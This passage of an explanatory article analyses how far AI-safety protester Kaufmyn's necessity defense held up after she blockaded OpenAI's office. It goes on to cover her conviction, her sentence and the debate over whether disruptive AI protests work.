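5. A reasonable person in the same circumstances would have believed it too.
6. She had not substantially contributed to the emergency herself.

She had to show that each of these was more likely true than not, a lower standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Failing on any one point would defeat the defense.

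Some of the requirements were easy for her to meet. She did not build the technology she was protesting. The blockade was peaceful, and OpenAI's offices were closed that Saturday. A chained front door could slow people escaping a fire, but prosecutors did not mention anyone inside, and that risk was tiny compared with the one she described.

Her sincerity was also hard to doubt, since she was willing to go to jail. Prosecutors could still have asked whether she believed the sit-in itself would prevent anything. Holdo (2026), in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, quotes her as saying that she wanted to "sound the alarm". A person who sincerely believes that AI may kill everyone can sit in front of a door just for publicity.

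#### Was there an emergency?

In *People v. Trujeque* (2015), which the legal research service Alexi quotes, the California Supreme Court said a defendant who claims necessity must offer evidence of an emergency and of "the imminence of greater harm". According to the notes to the jury instruction, the harm in such a case lies in the immediate future.

Kaufmyn's claim of a credible risk of extinction within one to three years is hard to fit into that. She made it in November 2025, nine months after the blockade, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. The period she described therefore ends roughly two to four years after the blockade.

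The best reply is that the last chance to prevent a disaster may come well before it happens. If developers could lose control of an AI system without warning and never regain it, waiting until the harm was obvious would be too late. This is a serious argument for regulating AI early, but it is too broad as a legal argument. It would apply equally on any other day, and nobody has identified a system that OpenAI was about to switch on that weekend. An emergency that lasts for years also gives people time to try other things.

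Speaking from jail in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, Kaufmyn also pointed to current harms, saying that AI was fueling surveillance, taking jobs and causing suicides and mass shootings. Those harms are more immediate than extinction, but it is difficult to see how closing one door for an afternoon would have prevented any of them.

#### Did she have a legal alternative?

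In *P. v. Pettway CA3*, the California Court of Appeal quotes an earlier case on when a defendant has no alternative. The defendant must face an imminent peril, and either have no time to go to the authorities or know that going to them would be futile.

Kaufmyn could not easily argue that she had no time to try lawful methods, so she had to show that they were futile. That argument had some support, since people had been rallying lawfully outside OpenAI for a year and the company had kept building more powerful models. But a lawful method that has not worked yet is not necessarily futile. Connor Leahy runs the American branch of ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers on the dangers of superintelligence. He told Democracy Now! in August 2026 that most people he talks to in Congress had not heard about these issues. If so, protesters had barely started lobbying Congress, the most obvious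 lawful alternative.

The protesters could also have held the same signs and given the same speeches on the public sidewalk a few feet away, losing only the ability to keep the door shut.

#### Would a reasonable person have done it?

Kaufmyn had a fair case that her fear was reasonable, because OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed it in writing. In 2023, he and many other AI leaders and scientists signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

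But she also had to show that a reasonable person would have thought the blockade necessary. The protesters put a lock on the door of a closed office, and the police cut it off the same afternoon. Hardly anyone would expect that to delay superintelligence. A more plausible theory is that blockades attract attention, which changes public opinion and leads to laws. Yet the more the defense relied on publicity, the harder it would have been to explain why a lawful protest was not enough.

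California also bars defendants from pleading necessity for interfering with another person's constitutional rights, a rule that courts have applied to protesters at abortion clinics. There is no sign that prosecutors tried to extend it to cover the rights of OpenAI's employees.

### What the jury heard

A judge must give the necessity instruction if the defendant asks for it and has substantial evidence, meaning enough for a reasonable jury to find all six points more likely true than not. Kaufmyn did not know on the morning of her first hearing whether the judge would give it. She told Gazetteer SF that the trial would probably last ten days with the necessity defense and be shorter without it. She also hoped to subpoena Altman again, but no report says he testified.

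The defense called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has warned about the dangers of AI for years. After the trial, Kaufmyn said she was surprised that the jury had found her guilty on every count "given the testimony we had" from him. None of the coverage describes what he told the court. He was well qualified to explain why an informed person might fear AI, which bears on whether there was an emergency and whether Kaufmyn's fear was reasonable. His expertise would have helped much less in showing that she had no alternative to blocking a door.

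It is unclear whether the jury was allowed to acquit her on grounds of necessity. The most direct evidence is ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report published after she went to jail, which says the jury was not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. That implies that the jurors considered the defense. But ynet relied at least partly on American and British coverage and may have summarized the outcome loosely.

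Russell's testimony had little bearing on whether Kaufmyn had trespassed, which also suggests that the jury was allowed to consider necessity. The jury probably did consider it and reject it. But the judge, Michael Begert, may instead have let Russell testify and then decided that the evidence as a whole was too weak to justify instructing the jury on necessity. A judge could easily have found too little evidence that the harm was imminent or that Kaufmyn lacked legal alternatives.

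### The verdict and sentence

San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins announced on 9 June 2026 that the jury had convicted Kaufmyn on all four misdemeanor counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

Kaufmyn later said of the verdict, "It really made me disappointed in humans." Michael Foley, who prosecuted the case, praised the jurors for staying focused on the facts and the law.

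One of the four convictions was apparently thrown out. Mishaan told Gazetteer SF that Begert had dismissed the business-interference count "because of first amendment issues". In August, Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) listed only the other three offenses, but Democracy Now! included interference among the charges for which she was in jail. Mishaan's account is the best available, because she was Kaufmyn's lawyer and the reports that include the count may have followed the prosecutors' June announcement.

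Begert's reasoning is not public. He may have had in mind the exception for people engaged in constitutionally protected activity on the premises, which is in Section 602.1 of the Penal Code, the section covering that count. The trespassing count also concerns interference with a business, but it applies to entering property with the intent to interfere, and it has no such written exception.

Begert was due to sentence Kaufmyn on 22 June. She had faced up to a year in jail and had guessed before the trial that she would get about 30 days. The sentence was lighter:

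- 14 days in jail. Mishaan expected her to serve seven, because each day in custody counts as two.
- Fines and fees, which she could settle with 128 hours of community service. That is 16 eight-hour days, so the service would take her longer than the jail term.
- An order to stay at least 20 yards away from OpenAI's headquarters.

The stay-away order could affect Kaufmyn's protests more than a week in jail would. The 20-yard distance (about 18 meters) would probably bar her from the stretch of sidewalk where the police had offered to let her protest in February 2025. Mishaan said she would challenge the order at the next court date. The outcome is unknown, as is whether Kaufmyn appealed her conviction.

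A convicted defendant, unlike an acquitted one, can ask a higher court to review how the judge handled the necessity defense. If Kaufmyn appeals, the ruling could make the defense easier or harder for later protesters to use.

### The first person jailed for protesting AI?

Kaufmyn turned herself in at San Francisco's Hall of Justice on Friday 14 August. She had turned 69 the day before, so reports of the verdict give her age as 68. *At 69, she's the first person jailed for protesting AI*, Shugerman's (2026) profile for the *San Francisco Standard*, describes her spending her birthday tailoring an old pair of jeans, talking to reporters and preparing for dinner with friends. She planned to bring coffee and doughnuts to her send-off at the courthouse.

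Shugerman's headline states as fact that Kaufmyn was the first person jailed for protesting AI. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) uses the more cautious "believed to be the first", and ynet limits the claim to protests specifically against AI development. None of these outlets explains how anyone verified the claim.

Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because Reichstadter had gone to jail over an AI protest eight months before Kaufmyn did. He was in custody for allegedly violating an order while he awaited trial, whereas a court had convicted and sentenced her. Holdo's version, that Kaufmyn was the first person *sentenced* to jail for protesting AI, fits the known facts.

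The phrase "for protesting" is also open to dispute. Prosecutors would point out that the police had offered to let the protest continue on the sidewalk. Kaufmyn's supporters would answer that she was on the property only to protest. Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement is over whether the purpose of a peaceful offense should affect the punishment.

### The argument over the sentence

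Jenkins said the verdict rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". That is a poor description of what happened, because the San Francisco District Attorney's own summary of the trial evidence does not identify anyone the protesters endangered. The better argument for the prosecution is about property and equal treatment. If sincere fear entitled people to lock a company's doors, anyone with an alarming enough belief could do the same to any business.

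Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and author of the book *Life 3.0*, objected on X that Kaufmyn was going to jail for nonviolent protest "while AI CEOs don't", even though the CEOs say their products might cause human extinction. His complaint is mostly about the law, since trespassing is illegal and building a dangerous AI system generally is not. Begert could not change that, but he could consider Kaufmyn's motives when sentencing her.

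The Human Rights Research Center, a small rights group, condemned the sentence and urged the authorities not to punish activists disproportionately. Its statement, *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI* (Khan, 2026), reported that supporters had called Kaufmyn the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk". The comparison is weak in one respect, because Parks disobeyed a rule that was itself unjust, while Kaufmyn doesn't object to trespassing laws in general and broke one to draw attention to a different issue.

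Holdo, a political scientist at Lund University in Sweden, makes the broadest case for Kaufmyn. He argues that citizens have a responsibility to disrupt as well as a right to protest. He draws on Jürgen Habermas, who saw civil disobedience as a way for citizens to sustain democracy, and on Clarissa Hayward, who argues that disruption forces people to confront injustices they would rather ignore. His argument supports tolerating disruptive protest, but he offers no evidence that blocking OpenAI's door changed anyone's mind.

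### Whether the blockades helped

Supporters of disruption usually turn to the climate movement for that evidence. Waging Nonviolence (2025), a publication about protest movements, credits Extinction Rebellion's disruption of central London in 2019 with forcing climate change into the headlines and leading Parliament to adopt the language of a "climate emergency". But that protest was much larger and longer than Stop AI's, with thousands of people on the streets for days compared with five at a door for an afternoon.

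At the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, urged people to take nonviolent direct action. He said that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". Only about 20 people attended. Kaufmyn partly blamed the court, which had not ordered her to appear until the previous Thursday. Turnout had been low before, though, and Stop AI's event page for the trial scheduled for January 2025 lists only five people as having gone. About 20 people also came when the group announced her sentence.

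Kaufmyn had said she wanted publicity from the trial, and her week in jail brought far more of it than the press conference, which only one news outlet attended. In August the *San Francisco Standard* and *The Guardian* covered her case, news sites in Britain, Israel and Jordan picked it up, and Democracy Now! broadcast her voice from the county jail.

It is less clear how much of this was due to the blockade. The headline focused on her age and the claim that she was the first, and AI was already prominent in the news that month. Khan notes that Senator Bernie Sanders had asked leading AI companies to pause development, and that more than 13,000 researchers and technology workers had called for an internationally coordinated slowdown. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that police arrested 13 students after a two-hour occupation of OpenAI's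 Washington office, four days before Kaufmyn went to jail. Khan writes that the students were also protesting about jobs, water use and political influence. Nothing connects their action to Stop AI, and no available figures show whether Kaufmyn's case brought the group new members.

Stop AI was already moving its protests away from OpenAI's offices. Kaufmyn said after her sentencing that the group had begun demonstrating at City Hall because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to win over the city's supervisors, especially the board's president, Rafael Mandelman, whom she knew from City College and who had once attended her divorce party. The supervisors cannot impose the worldwide ban that Stop AI wants, but they could publicly endorse it. Lobbying them fits poorly with her defense at trial, which required her to show that lawful alternatives of this kind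 were inadequate.

The wider AI safety movement has never agreed on how confrontational to be. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how, for most of its history, the movement worked through research jobs at AI companies and posts in government. Some advocates later turned to public campaigns and protests. When Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic in 2025, a commenter on the forum post *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* argued that such protests mainly reach people who already agree, and encourage others in the movement to harm themselves for the same attention. Another commenter thought effective altruists, many of whom work on AI safety, were "way too quick" to decide that hunger strikes are useless.

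The dispute was still going on in December 2026. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026), an article in the San Francisco news site Mission Local, discussed the gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how reluctant they are to take drastic measures. When Pho wrote it, Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters.
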